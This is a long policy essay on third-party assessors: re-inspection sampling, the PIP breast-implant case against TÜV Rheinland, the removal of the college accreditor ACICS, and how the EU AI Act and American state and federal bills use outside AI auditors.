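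The proposed consulting limits were fairly mild. A hospital on a three-year cycle could still buy advice from its assessor for the first two years. The limits would stop an assessor from coaching a hospital just before its assessment, but the assessor would still have a paying client it didn't want to upset. CMS could test whether this matters by comparing the disparity rates of hospitals that buy consulting from their assessor with those of hospitals that don't, if the assessors' reports name their clients.

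The change in standards is probably more important. Under the older rules, assessors could write their own standards, as long as these were, as a whole, at least as strict as Medicare's. A hospital could therefore meet its assessor's requirements and still fail one of Medicare's. CMS (2026) says the new rule requires the assessors of more than 9,000 healthcare facilities to use Medicare standards, and Medical Laboratory Observer's *CMS Administrator Dr. Mehmet Oz* (2026) reports that they must also produce detailed tables matching their standards to Medicare's. This should make it harder for assessors to blame a missed fault on a difference in wording.

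### How many firms to re-inspect

Suppose an overseer re-inspects 100 certified firms, chosen at random, and finds that assessors missed a serious fault at eight of them. The best estimate of the rate among all certified firms is 8%, but a different 100 might easily have produced five misses, or eleven. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5% to 15%. If the true rate were below 3.5%, a sample of 100 would contain eight or more misses less than one time in 40, and if it were above 15%, eight or fewer would be about as unlikely. An overseer that wants assessors to miss serious faults at no more than 5% of firms therefore can't tell from this sample whether they are meeting that target.

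Finding no misses is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the overseer re-inspects 60 firms and finds none. If assessors were missing faults at 5% of firms, the chance of this result would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or a little under 5%. So the sample only just rules out a true rate of 5%, and it can't rule out 3% or 4%. Dividing three by the number of re-inspections gives roughly the highest rate that is still plausible after no misses.

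Four times as many re-inspections make the interval only about half as wide, so 32 misses in 400 would give a range of about 5.5% to 11%. The number of re-inspections matters much more than the share of firms they cover, unless the overseer checks a large part of the total. When CMS cut its target from 5% of Joint Commission hospitals to 1%, GAO calculated that the margin of error on an estimate of 50% would grow from 6 percentage points either way to about 11. The new target was 72 hospitals in fiscal 2004, and CMS planned to use 17 of those surveys for a different purpose.

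The overseer also needs enough re-inspections of each assessor. States re-inspected 99 hospitals in 2019, not counting psychiatric ones. If CMS had divided these in proportion to the number of hospitals each assessor had in 2021, ACHC would have had about two, which is too few to judge it by. It would be better to draw a separate sample of roughly equal size for each assessor and then weight the results.

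Suppose one assessor has 2,900 hospitals and another has 100. Re-inspecting 60 from each shows that the first missed faults at 10% of its sample and the second at 30%. Pooling the two samples gives a rate of 20%. Weighting each assessor by its number of hospitals gives (290 + 30) ÷ 3,000, or about 11%, which is the right figure for the whole scheme. GAO criticised CMS for skipping this kind of adjustment even though its hospitals had unequal chances of selection.

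CMS also re-inspects hospitals in response to complaints. These re-inspections are useful, but they can't be used to estimate how often assessors miss faults, because hospitals with faults tend to draw more complaints. Suppose 1,000 hospitals have passed, and 50 of them have a serious fault that the assessor missed. Patients or staff file complaints against 20 of those 50 and 19 of the 950 sound hospitals. CMS re-inspects all 39 and finds serious faults at 20, or 51%. Taking that as the rate for all 1,000 hospitals would overstate the true rate, 5%, about tenfold.

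The error can also be in the opposite direction for faults that patients don't notice, such as a sprinkler system that nobody has inspected. The rate would also change if the overseer advertised its complaints line, even if the assessors' work stayed the same.

Complaints are still the best way to find bad hospitals quickly. In the example, 39 re-inspections prompted by complaints found 20 faulty hospitals, whereas 39 random ones would find about two. An overseer with a small budget will therefore be tempted to spend it all on complaints. If it does, it will fix more hospitals this year but won't know whether its assessors are getting better or worse. It should set aside some money for random re-inspections every year and publish the two sets of results separately.

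## Removing a failing assessor and assigning liability

An overseer that re-inspects enough firms will eventually find an assessor that passes too many bad ones. It then has to decide whether to remove that assessor, a question that took the US Department of Education six years to settle for the college accreditor ACICS. Courts may also have to decide whether the assessor is liable to the people its mistakes have hurt. Courts in at least five countries have considered this in the case of PIP, the French maker of breast implants.

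### What PIP hid and what TÜV Rheinland examined

PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. In 2004, after the EU moved breast implants into its highest-risk class, TÜV also reviewed and certified the design of PIP's silicone implant. The design specified one filling, a gel made by the American company NuSil.

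Criminal investigators later established that PIP had been using an unapproved gel since October 2002. Its purchases of NuSil gel fell sharply that year. In 2004 it bought none, yet it made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years together. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but left the NuSil records alone. Anyone who compared its NuSil purchases with the number of implants it made could have worked out that the implants contained something else.

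TÜV's auditors checked PIP's purchasing department during audits between November 2004 and February 2009. Some told investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, counts 13 TÜV checks at PIP's premises between October 1997 and January 2010, none of which found a breach. PIP knew when the auditors were coming, and its staff hid the unapproved gel only when they heard of an audit.

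The French health products regulator found the gel during an inspection on 16 and 17 March 2010, after the implants had ruptured at an abnormal rate. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for fraud and died in 2019.

Implant-Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) says that PIP sold about a million of the implants worldwide and that 400,000 women suffered damage to their health. The second figure probably counts every woman who received the implants, since many of the implants never ruptured. About 30,000 of the women were French, and more than 18,000 of them had their implants removed, many presumably as a precaution, as the health ministry had recommended.

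### The Schmitt ruling

The victims couldn't recover much from PIP. It was bankrupt, and a French appeal court capped its insurer's cover at €3 million, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. Spread over the 13,456 women whose claims another French judgment accepted, that comes to a little over €200 each. The women needed a defendant with money, so many of them sued TÜV.

One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 and argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim. The second reasoned that she had no part in the contract between PIP and TÜV, and that extending it to outsiders would make TÜV's liability indefinite. It also thought that announced visits were enough when nobody suspected wrongdoing. Germany's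 Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body has to do.

In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had a duty "to be alert". If it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate should stand. The Court reasoned that the body's legal obligations would otherwise have no effect. The body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records.

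The Court also held that a notified body's work exists to protect patients, which the German appeal court had denied, but that this did not in itself entitle patients to compensation. The directive required notified bodies to carry liability insurance but didn't specify when they were liable, so the Court left that to each country's law. National courts only had to treat these claims as well as similar domestic ones and avoid making them practically impossible to win.

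### Why France and Germany disagreed

Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 (DW, *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants*, 2017). In another patient's case, the same court held that patients couldn't rely on TÜV's contract with PIP (Bundesgerichtshof, *Haftung der vom Hersteller fehlerhafter Silikonbrustimplantate beauftragten Benannten Stelle gegenüber Patientinnen*, 2020). TÜV Rheinland reports more than 240 German decisions in its favour and says the last claim there ended in 2023 (*PIP breast implants*, 2023). Courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain have also dismissed claims.

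French courts reached conflicting decisions on whether the German certifier TÜV was liable in the breast implant case. A court ordered TÜV to pay millions of euros in damages in 2013. An appeal court cleared it in 2015, so hundreds of women would have to repay their damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). The Cour de cassation overturned that ruling in 2018 and ordered a new hearing, according to Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018).

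In a separate group of cases, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence held TÜV liable in February 2021. It accepted the claims of 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others whose papers didn't prove they had the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, press release, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). Three months later the Paris appeal court also held TÜV liable, but only from September 2006. TÜV's lawyer told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the Paris decision contradicted a Versailles ruling from January 2021.

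The Cour de cassation settled the question of fault in May 2023, when it accepted the Aix court's finding that the missing purchases were an obvious anomaly that called for an unannounced visit. That visit would have uncovered the gel, and asking NuSil about its deliveries would have confirmed the substitution. The court also upheld the liability of TÜV's French sister company, which had done much of the auditing as a subcontractor.

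But the Cour de cassation quashed the order to pay compensation. The Aix court had blamed TÜV for every implant certified from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and TÜV's auditors should have noticed it at their audit in November 2004. In a companion case, the Cour de cassation (2023) found that the Paris court had made the opposite mistake by starting as late as September 2006. A woman who received her implants in 2003 may therefore get nothing from TÜV, while one who received the same implants in 2005 could be compensated. The appeal court in Lyon has to work out the consequences.

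In another French case, a court ordered TÜV in January 2024 to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, most of them British, and TÜV's lawyer recommended an appeal. The Cour de cassation confirmed in two rulings, in January and June 2024, that a certifier can be liable if it should have made a surprise inspection that could have exposed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac 2025, in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*).

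### How far an assessor may trust its client

Under these rulings, a notified body could assume its client was honest until something suggested otherwise. It then had to follow up, and in France it has to compensate patients if it failed to do so.

TÜV says it met this duty. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses that PIP gave TÜV's auditors extensive false documentation and also deceived the health authorities. TÜV's role was to check PIP's procedures, not to test implants, and the French criminal courts found that TÜV was a victim of the fraud. TÜV also told the Cour de cassation that comparing gel with implants was complicated because its auditors would have had to pick out one gel from many raw materials, separate the silicone implants from PIP's other products, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It added that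 PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers' until late 2009.

These are good arguments for most years, but not for 2004. Old stock might explain a few months without an order, but PIP's purchases had already been falling for two years, and it was making implants faster than before. The criminal verdict doesn't rule out negligence, because an assessor can be both deceived and careless.

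The German and French courts also worked from different accounts of what TÜV had examined. The German courts understood that TÜV had never inspected PIP's business records. The French courts found that its auditors had checked the purchasing department, so they had access to the evidence. If an assessor has a duty to investigate only after seeing something suspicious, an assessor that examines less is less likely to incur that duty.

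The remedy is to require some checks even when nothing looks wrong. The EU's 2017 device regulation now requires surprise visits at least once every five years. In 2013 the Commission also recommended that notified bodies compare the quantity of critical materials a maker buys with the quantity of products it finishes, the check that would have caught PIP.

### ACICS and the colleges it approved

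American students can use federal grants and loans only at colleges approved by an accreditor that the Department of Education recognises. One of these accreditors was the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS), which estimated that the colleges it accredited had about 600,000 students in 2016 (Sutherland, *Department of Education Moves to Withdraw ACICS' Recognition*).

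The colleges ACICS accredited included two large for-profit chains, Corinthian Colleges, which collapsed in 2015, and ITT Technical Institute, which closed in September 2016. Both had kept their accreditation despite widespread findings of fraud and dismal graduation rates (Leckrone (2022), in *Education Dept. Drops Embattled College Accreditor ACICS*). Students at both chains had taken out federal loans that depended on ACICS's approval.

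To remove an accreditor, the U.S. Department of Education first gets recommendations from its own staff and an independent advisory committee. A senior official then decides, and the accreditor can appeal to the Secretary of Education and then go to court. According to the department, the senior official ended ACICS's recognition in September 2016, and the Secretary, John King, rejected its appeal that December. Its colleges had 18 months to find another accreditor.

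ACICS sued. In March 2018, less than three months before the colleges' deadline, a federal judge ruled that the department had to consider more evidence and sent the decision back. The next Secretary, Betsy DeVos, reinstated ACICS later that year.

The department's staff recommended removal again in January 2021, and the advisory committee agreed in March. The senior official's decision that June to remove ACICS drew on four inquiries into its compliance (U.S. Department of Education, 2021). ACICS appealed, which suspended the decision for more than a year. Student Defense (2022), a legal advocacy group, complained about the delay at the time. In August 2022 Deputy Secretary Cindy Marten upheld the removal. She wrote that ACICS's continuing failure to comply fully with a single criterion was reason enough, according to Ferguson (2022).

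ACICS said that the process had been full of procedural defects and political prejudice since 2016 (Career Education Review's *ACICS Files Appeal to the Secretary of Education*). It had some reason to think so, since one administration removed it, the next restored it and a third removed it again. But the department's staff and the bipartisan advisory committee had recommended removal in both 2016 and 2021. Student Defense, one of its critics, said that ACICS had accredited a school that didn't exist.

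By August 2022, ACICS accredited only 27 colleges in the federal aid system. They had 3,800 students, less than 1% of the 2016 total. ACICS counted 44 institutions, probably including some that didn't take federal aid. The other colleges it had accredited in 2016 had closed or found other accreditors during the six-year dispute.

The remaining colleges could keep their federal aid for up to 18 months while they looked for another accreditor. According to Higher Ed Dive, each college had to submit a plan within 30 days showing where its students could finish their courses if it closed. It also had to warn students that they might lose their aid, stop enrolling anyone who couldn't finish in time, and provide a financial guarantee to protect taxpayers. ACICS (2022) announced in September that it would not appeal and would dissolve.

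### Why overseers seldom remove an assessor

ACICS is unusual among failing assessors because it eventually lost its recognition. Aristotle, the children's privacy assessor, withdrew before the FTC had removed it. TÜV Rheinland received its designation under the EU's 2017 device regulation while the PIP cases were still in court.

The most obvious reason is that removal hurts the assessor's clients first. Immediate removal could cut off aid to hundreds of thousands of students, many of them at colleges that had done nothing wrong. Removal can also cause problems outside the scheme, because other authorities rely on the same approval. When the department removed ACICS, it had to write to state authorities and other accreditors about the effects on colleges' licences and graduates' professional qualifications (U.S. Department of Education, 2022).

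The harm is greater when few other assessors can take over the work. The Joint Commission's rivals, for example, couldn't quickly absorb all its hospitals. In accounting, a criminal conviction over Enron destroyed Arthur Andersen in 2002. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then the firm had lost its clients and staff, and large companies had four big auditors to choose from instead of five.

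An overseer also needs evidence that will survive an appeal, which it often lacks. Corinthian's collapse showed that a bad college had kept its accreditation, but not how many other bad colleges ACICS had passed. Re-inspecting a random sample of the institutions an assessor has passed would give the overseer an error rate it could defend in court. Officials who remove an assessor also admit that they should not have approved it or that they failed to notice its decline.

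### Penalties short of removal

An overseer that can only warn an assessor or remove it will mostly send warnings. Suppose removal would cost an assessor $10 million, but the overseer is so reluctant to do it that it removes only one in 200 assessors that skip their checks. The expected penalty for skipping checks is then $50,000. If the overseer could instead fine assessors $500,000 and did so in one case out of four, the expected penalty would be $125,000, and no client would lose its certificate.

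| Penalty | Cost to the assessor | Effect on its clients |
|---|---|---|
| Extra re-inspections at its own expense | Moderate, and it ends when the results improve | A second visit for some |
| A fine | Whatever the overseer sets | None directly, though fees may rise |
| A ban on new clients | Lost growth | None for existing clients |
| Loss of approval for one type of product | Part of its business | Some have to move |
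| Removal | All of its business under the scheme | All have to move |

The ban on new clients looks especially useful. It stops the problem from growing and gives other assessors time to hire before they have to take on the failing assessor's existing clients. But those clients keep their lenient assessments in the meantime, so the overseer should combine the ban with extra re-inspections.

### What happens to certificates after removal

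When an assessor is removed, somebody has to decide whether its certificates are still valid. Cancelling them all punishes sound firms, but leaving them in force means relying on judgement the overseer has just found unreliable. The department's arrangement for ACICS was a sensible compromise because the colleges kept their aid for a fixed time but, during that time, couldn't recruit students they might later strand.

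A scheme for products could work the same way. An implant maker would have, say, a year to find a new assessor, and could keep supplying existing customers but not launch new models. The overseer should re-inspect the riskiest products immediately, since a faulty one could otherwise stay on sale for the whole year. Writing these rules in advance also helps, because officials are more likely to act if they already know what will happen to an assessor's 500 clients than if they have to invent a transition under pressure.

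### Publishing findings and reporting faults

Publishing an assessor's failures helps clients to leave early. ACICS's colleges received bad news about their accreditor for six years, and by the end very few still depended on it. This was only a partial success, since many of the colleges had closed. Publicity can also drive clients away from an assessor that later turns out to be competent, as Andersen's overturned conviction suggests. The overseer could publish the assessor's reply alongside the finding.

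Assessors also have information that the overseer needs. Under the old EU directive, a notified body that suspended or withdrew a certificate had to tell its national authority, which had to tell the other member states and the Commission. TÜV suspended PIP's certificates in 2010, after the regulator had already found the unapproved gel. A reporting duty that starts only when the assessor has reached a conclusion will miss cases like this.

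A better rule would make assessors report serious doubts they can't resolve within a fixed time, say 30 days, and any client that leaves in the middle of an assessment. The overseer could then compare reports from different assessors. One unexplained gap in a maker's purchases might mean little, but if the maker has also just left another assessor, the overseer has a good reason to visit. Assessors may worry that clients will sue them for reporting, so the law should protect reports made in good faith.

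### Whether the assessor should pay

The case for liability is that victims don't have to wait for an overseer to admit a mistake. They have a reason to look for evidence, and an assessor that expects to pay for missing a fraud has a reason to look for fraud.

In February 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women in the PIP case an average of €16,555 each (Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023)), and the average in the January 2024 judgment was about the same. If all 13,456 women in the Aix case received that much, the total would be about €220 million.

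Suppose a notified body has 1,000 clients, comparing materials with output costs €2,000 per client per year, and a fraud on this scale happens once in 20 years. The check costs €2 million a year, against an expected liability of €11 million a year, so it is worth doing if it would catch at least about one such fraud in five. Without liability, the assessor would save money by skipping the check, unless the overseer required it or the assessor feared for its reputation.

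Liability gives a small assessor much less reason to do the check. An assessor with only €5 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is €250,000 a year, and it would save money by skipping the check and risking bankruptcy. The law therefore also needs to require insurance, as EU law does, and the cover has to be large enough. PIP's own cover of €3 million was about 1% of what its victims might be owed.

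Opponents reply that assessors charge modest fees and can't bear the cost of their clients' crimes. French courts made the TÜV companies jointly responsible for the victims' losses, and because PIP is bankrupt, the companies could have to pay for all of them. Assessors might leave the market, or protect themselves by demanding more paperwork and refusing to certify unfamiliar products, which would hurt patients who need new devices.

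There is little evidence that liability drives assessors out of the market. Just after the EU Court ruled, Pharma Intelligence's *European Court Weighs In On TÜV Rheinland PIP Case* (2017) said that notified bodies had reason to be nervous. Their number did fall over the following years, but the EU was tightening its approval rules at the same time, so liability may have had little to do with it. TÜV stayed in the business. Some defensive behaviour would also be welcome, such as counting clients' raw materials for fear of a lawsuit, because that is part of a notified body's job.

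Comparing French and German notified bodies wouldn't settle the matter, because the law that applies doesn't depend only on where the assessor is based. A German company had to defend itself in French courts against mostly British plaintiffs, so any notified body with a French client has reason to worry about being sued there.

Liability is also a slow deterrent. TÜV's auditors missed the purchases in 2004, the fraud came out in 2010, and the courts were still deciding who should be paid in 2024. A manager setting this year's audit budget may not care much about a judgment 20 years away. A fine from the overseer would come sooner, so liability works better as an addition to supervision than as a substitute.

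Full immunity for assessors would leave victims of an insolvent firm with nobody to sue, and it would remove the assessor's reason to care about harms that the overseer doesn't notice. It is attractive in a new field, where a government may struggle to find any insurer willing to cover assessors, but a narrower protection would probably work as well. An assessor could be immune for an honest judgement that turned out to be wrong, but liable if it skipped a required check or ignored a warning in its own files. Its liability could also be capped, provided that the cap rises with the number of people who use the product and that the assessed firm has to insure itself for damages above the cap.

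## How AI laws now use outside assessors

The European Union gave outside assessors a formal role in AI law with its AI Act of 2024, and several American states and members of Congress have since written their own versions. All of these laws and proposals let the developer pay the assessor. They differ most in what the developer gets for passing. Under the European law it gets permission to sell, while under California's it gets very little.

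### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, and Annex III lists these uses, which include screening job applicants, marking exams, scoring credit and identifying people by their faces. Others are high-risk because they are a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check under EU law, such as a medical device or a lift. Developers of both kinds must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and complete a conformity assessment before they sell the system.

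For most Annex III uses, developers do the assessment themselves. Under a procedure called internal control (Annex VI), the developer checks its quality-management system, compares its technical file with the Act's requirements and signs a declaration of conformity. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants never has to show the software to an outside assessor, although a national authority can ask for the technical file later.

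Biometric systems, which identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits or infer their emotions, are the exception. Their developers must use a notified body, under Annex VII, unless they have fully applied harmonised standards or the substitute specifications that the Commission can issue. The notified body audits the quality-management system, reads the technical file and gets access to the training and test data. It can run its own tests and, if other checks can't establish whether the system complies, ask for the trained model. The certificate lasts up to four years, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. If the system is for the police or immigration authorities, a public authority acts as the notified body.

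Every developer of a biometric system needs an outside assessor (a notified body) until standards exist, after which most can probably stop using one. The argument is that developers need less checking when they have a detailed standard to follow. But a developer can misapply a standard, and under internal control nobody outside the company would notice until the system was in use.

AI in a regulated product follows the assessment procedure in that product's own law. For example, software that helps doctors read X-rays often needs assessment by a notified body under the Medical Device Regulation, and the same body checks the AI requirements at the same time.

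Completing the assessment lets a developer sell its system, and following a harmonised standard gives the system a presumption of conformity. National authorities can still order the system off the market. Judging by the James Elliott ruling on crushed stone, the presumption also wouldn't settle a customer's claim for damages.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, follow separate rules and don't need a notified body. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, and the Commission's AI Office can appoint independent experts to check. A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 also commits its signatories to using outside evaluators in many cases.

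### What the EU changed in 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It came into force six days before the Annex III duties were due to start. Legislators said they postponed the duties because the standards were late and member states were late in setting up their authorities and conformity assessment procedures.

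In 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, but the draft on quality management went out for public comment only in October 2025. A harmonised standard takes six years on average, and at that pace the full set would be ready in 2029, after both new dates. Unless the standards bodies work much faster than usual, every developer of a biometric system will need a notified body at the same time.

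The EU had already run short of notified bodies for medical devices in this way. To avoid a repeat, the Commission proposed in November 2025 that the AI duties start a set time after it confirmed that the standards were available, and no later than the dates above. The Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which are easier for developers to plan around. But if the standards are delayed again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027.

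The 2026 regulation also tries to increase the number of assessors:

- A body that already assesses products such as medical devices can make a single application and go through one assessment, where the product law provides for this, instead of applying separately under each law.
- Existing notified bodies for products can assess high-risk AI in those products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026.
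- The Commission is responsible for assessing systems that the AI Office supervises and that need a third-party check. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

The 18-month window closes in late January 2028, about six months before the product duties begin. After that, a body will need its own designation under the AI Act to do this work. It would probably do best to apply early, since the first designation under the Medical Device Regulation took 14 months.

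Other changes reduce the demand for outside assessment. The regulation narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude software that only helps the user or makes the product more efficient. It also clarifies that putting high-risk AI in a product doesn't automatically require a notified body, so the maker can still rely on harmonised standards instead if the product's own law allows it. The regulation repeats a rule from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act that a system meeting that act's requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the maker's declaration covers them. This is a form of deemed status, which the maker can sometimes get through its own declaration, without an outside assessor.

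### California's SB 813

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes the first version of SB 813, a 2025 bill. Under that version, the state's Attorney General would have designated private assessors to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. Fathom, the group that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the assessors and estimated that only a handful of organisations were qualified.

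Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, argued that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies to regulate. They said independent experts could update their standards more quickly while still answering to the government.

The committee's staff were unconvinced. In their example, a company buys a certified application for its driverless cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family couldn't recover anything from the developer or the company, because the defence covered everyone who used a certified system and neither of them had meant to cause harm. The staff thought companies would have a reason not to look for problems, since they could only lose the defence by knowing too much. They also expected assessors to compete by lowering their standards.

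The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that a developer could already show a court that it had followed good standards, so the shield would matter mainly when the standards were bad. Trade associations also opposed the bill. TechNet wanted the state to use established standards bodies such as ISO, and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were undefined.

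In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. The presumption protected only developers, and it was weak because a plaintiff could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. In the committee's example, the family could have sued the car company as usual, and could also have sued the developer if they had some evidence that the developer had been careless.

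By January 2026 the bill had been restructured around a state commission working with assessors, now called independent verification organisations (IVOs), as the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) describes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) analysed the version that reached the committee in July. In that version, the state commission would have written a minimum standard, to test whether a system complied with state law, and an advanced standard for developers that wanted to show they did much better.

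The consumer attorneys and the children's and civil society groups that had fought the liability shield were no longer listed as opponents, leaving business groups. The Chamber of Commerce argued that seven commissioners couldn't know enough about healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet warned of a patchwork of state rules, citing an Ohio proposal for IVOs and a Connecticut pilot. In August BSA, a software industry group, argued that the bill could pull California away from international standards. Supporters such as the Alliance for Secure AI replied that nobody had yet set reliable criteria for who was qualified to test AI, and that a standing body, unlike a statute, could keep its standards up to date.

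#### What the governor signed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much smaller bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, has no commission or two-tier standards. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating assessors and the procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the firms it assesses. An assessor can charge those firms reasonable market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result.

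No developer has to use an assessor. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a state-identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Assembly committee had added nearly the same words in July.

The clause refers to an audit being performed but doesn't mention whether the system passed. A developer can tell the court that it paid for an independent audit, and the family in the driverless car example can presumably ask what the auditors found. This seems little different from the position before the law, when courts could already weigh such evidence, as the consumer attorneys had pointed out. Opponents of the shield therefore got almost everything they wanted.

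Developers may not see why they should volunteer. CIO Dive notes that businesses could already commission independent tests, so the law mainly adds an official list of assessors. That list could still help a hospital choosing between two AI products, or a government buyer. The Judiciary Committee's staff suggested in 2025 that customers' trust might be enough of an incentive. If it isn't, the state's designated assessors will have few clients, and the state will find it hard to keep good ones.

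The law also requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the systems work, and rival companies may challenge each other's misleading claims. But the companies also share an interest in standards that all of them can meet cheaply. The agency makes the final decision and must publish its criteria, which should help limit the companies' influence.

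McNerney presented the law more ambitiously, saying in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was leading because Washington was unable or unwilling to act. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state can hardly designate anyone until it has written its criteria.

### California's register of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of a firm's AI controls under state law without registering. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

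Registration requires much less than designation under SB 813 and covers more people. It gives the state a list of auditors and a way to stop the worst ones, but it won't help customers identify the good ones.

California's legislature weakened the auditor independence rules before passing the law. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. It also bars them from auditing a client if another relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The law apparently has no equivalent of Sarbanes-Oxley's one-year wait, so an AI auditor could issue a favourable report and immediately start discussing a job with the client.

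Accountants can avoid some of the reporting and independence rules because they already have a regulator, the California Board of Accountancy, which will investigate complaints about them. This spares them from following two sets of rules, but the accounting rules were designed for checking financial accounts, and the board may not have anyone who can judge the quality of an AI audit.

The register also costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year, based on an earlier version of the bill. If 50 auditors registered and fees had to cover the full amount, each would pay at least $100,000 a year. Small specialist firms could struggle to pay that, so the state may have to cover some of it.

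### Illinois, Connecticut and Virginia

California's legislators had tried several times to require AI audits. An early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, would have required a yearly audit, but the final version didn't. Legislators also dropped audit clauses from bills on health algorithms and chatbots. According to the Assembly committee, no bill requiring AI audits had become law by July 2026. Business groups had told the legislature that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no agreed procedures and few people able to do the work.

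Illinois's SB 315 applies to companies that develop large foundation models (models trained on broad data for many uses) and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they do. The auditor gets access to the materials it reasonably needs. Its report states whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any significant departures, and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer publishes a summary, and the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can see the report itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

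The audit checks whether each developer follows a plan that the developer wrote itself. Suppose one developer promises to test whether its models can help with biological weapons before every release, and another promises to do so once a year. The second developer passes its audit after one test, even if it released six models that year. The auditor can recommend better ways to comply with the plan, but its role doesn't include deciding whether the plan is good enough.

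The limit has an advantage, because auditors know how to compare a company's records with its published plan, whereas few people can say what an adequate plan would look like. Publication also puts some pressure on a developer whose plan is visibly weaker than its rivals'. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but those barely exist for AI yet, so the early audits may vary a lot.

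Illinois makes the audit a legal duty, so a favourable report shows that the developer has complied with the law but doesn't shield it from lawsuits. This largely avoids the moral hazard that worried California's staff. The developer's only legal reason to look for a lenient auditor is to avoid trouble with the state, though that may be reason enough.

Connecticut has chosen a pilot with up to five assessors, which began in SB 5 and now operates under the terms of a later act, HB 5222. The state would learn most by having two assessors examine the same system without seeing each other's work. If they disagreed, it would know that a favourable verdict depended partly on which assessor the developer had hired. Virginia has only commissioned a study, which was due in November 2026.

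### The federal FRONTIER bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its requirements increase with the company's size. Both size tests look at the previous 36 months:

- A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor each year to check that it follows the plan, much as in Illinois.
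- A very large developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It must do all of this and also hire an assessor with a federal licence to judge whether its plan and safeguards are good enough.

A new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would issue the licences. The June draft that preceded the bill had required large developers to use licensed assessors, so the sponsors have narrowed the duty.

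The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds but can't lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law until Congress changed it. The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider improvements in efficiency, which is odd because raising the thresholds would only exempt more models.

#### What the assessor decides

Licensed assessors must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

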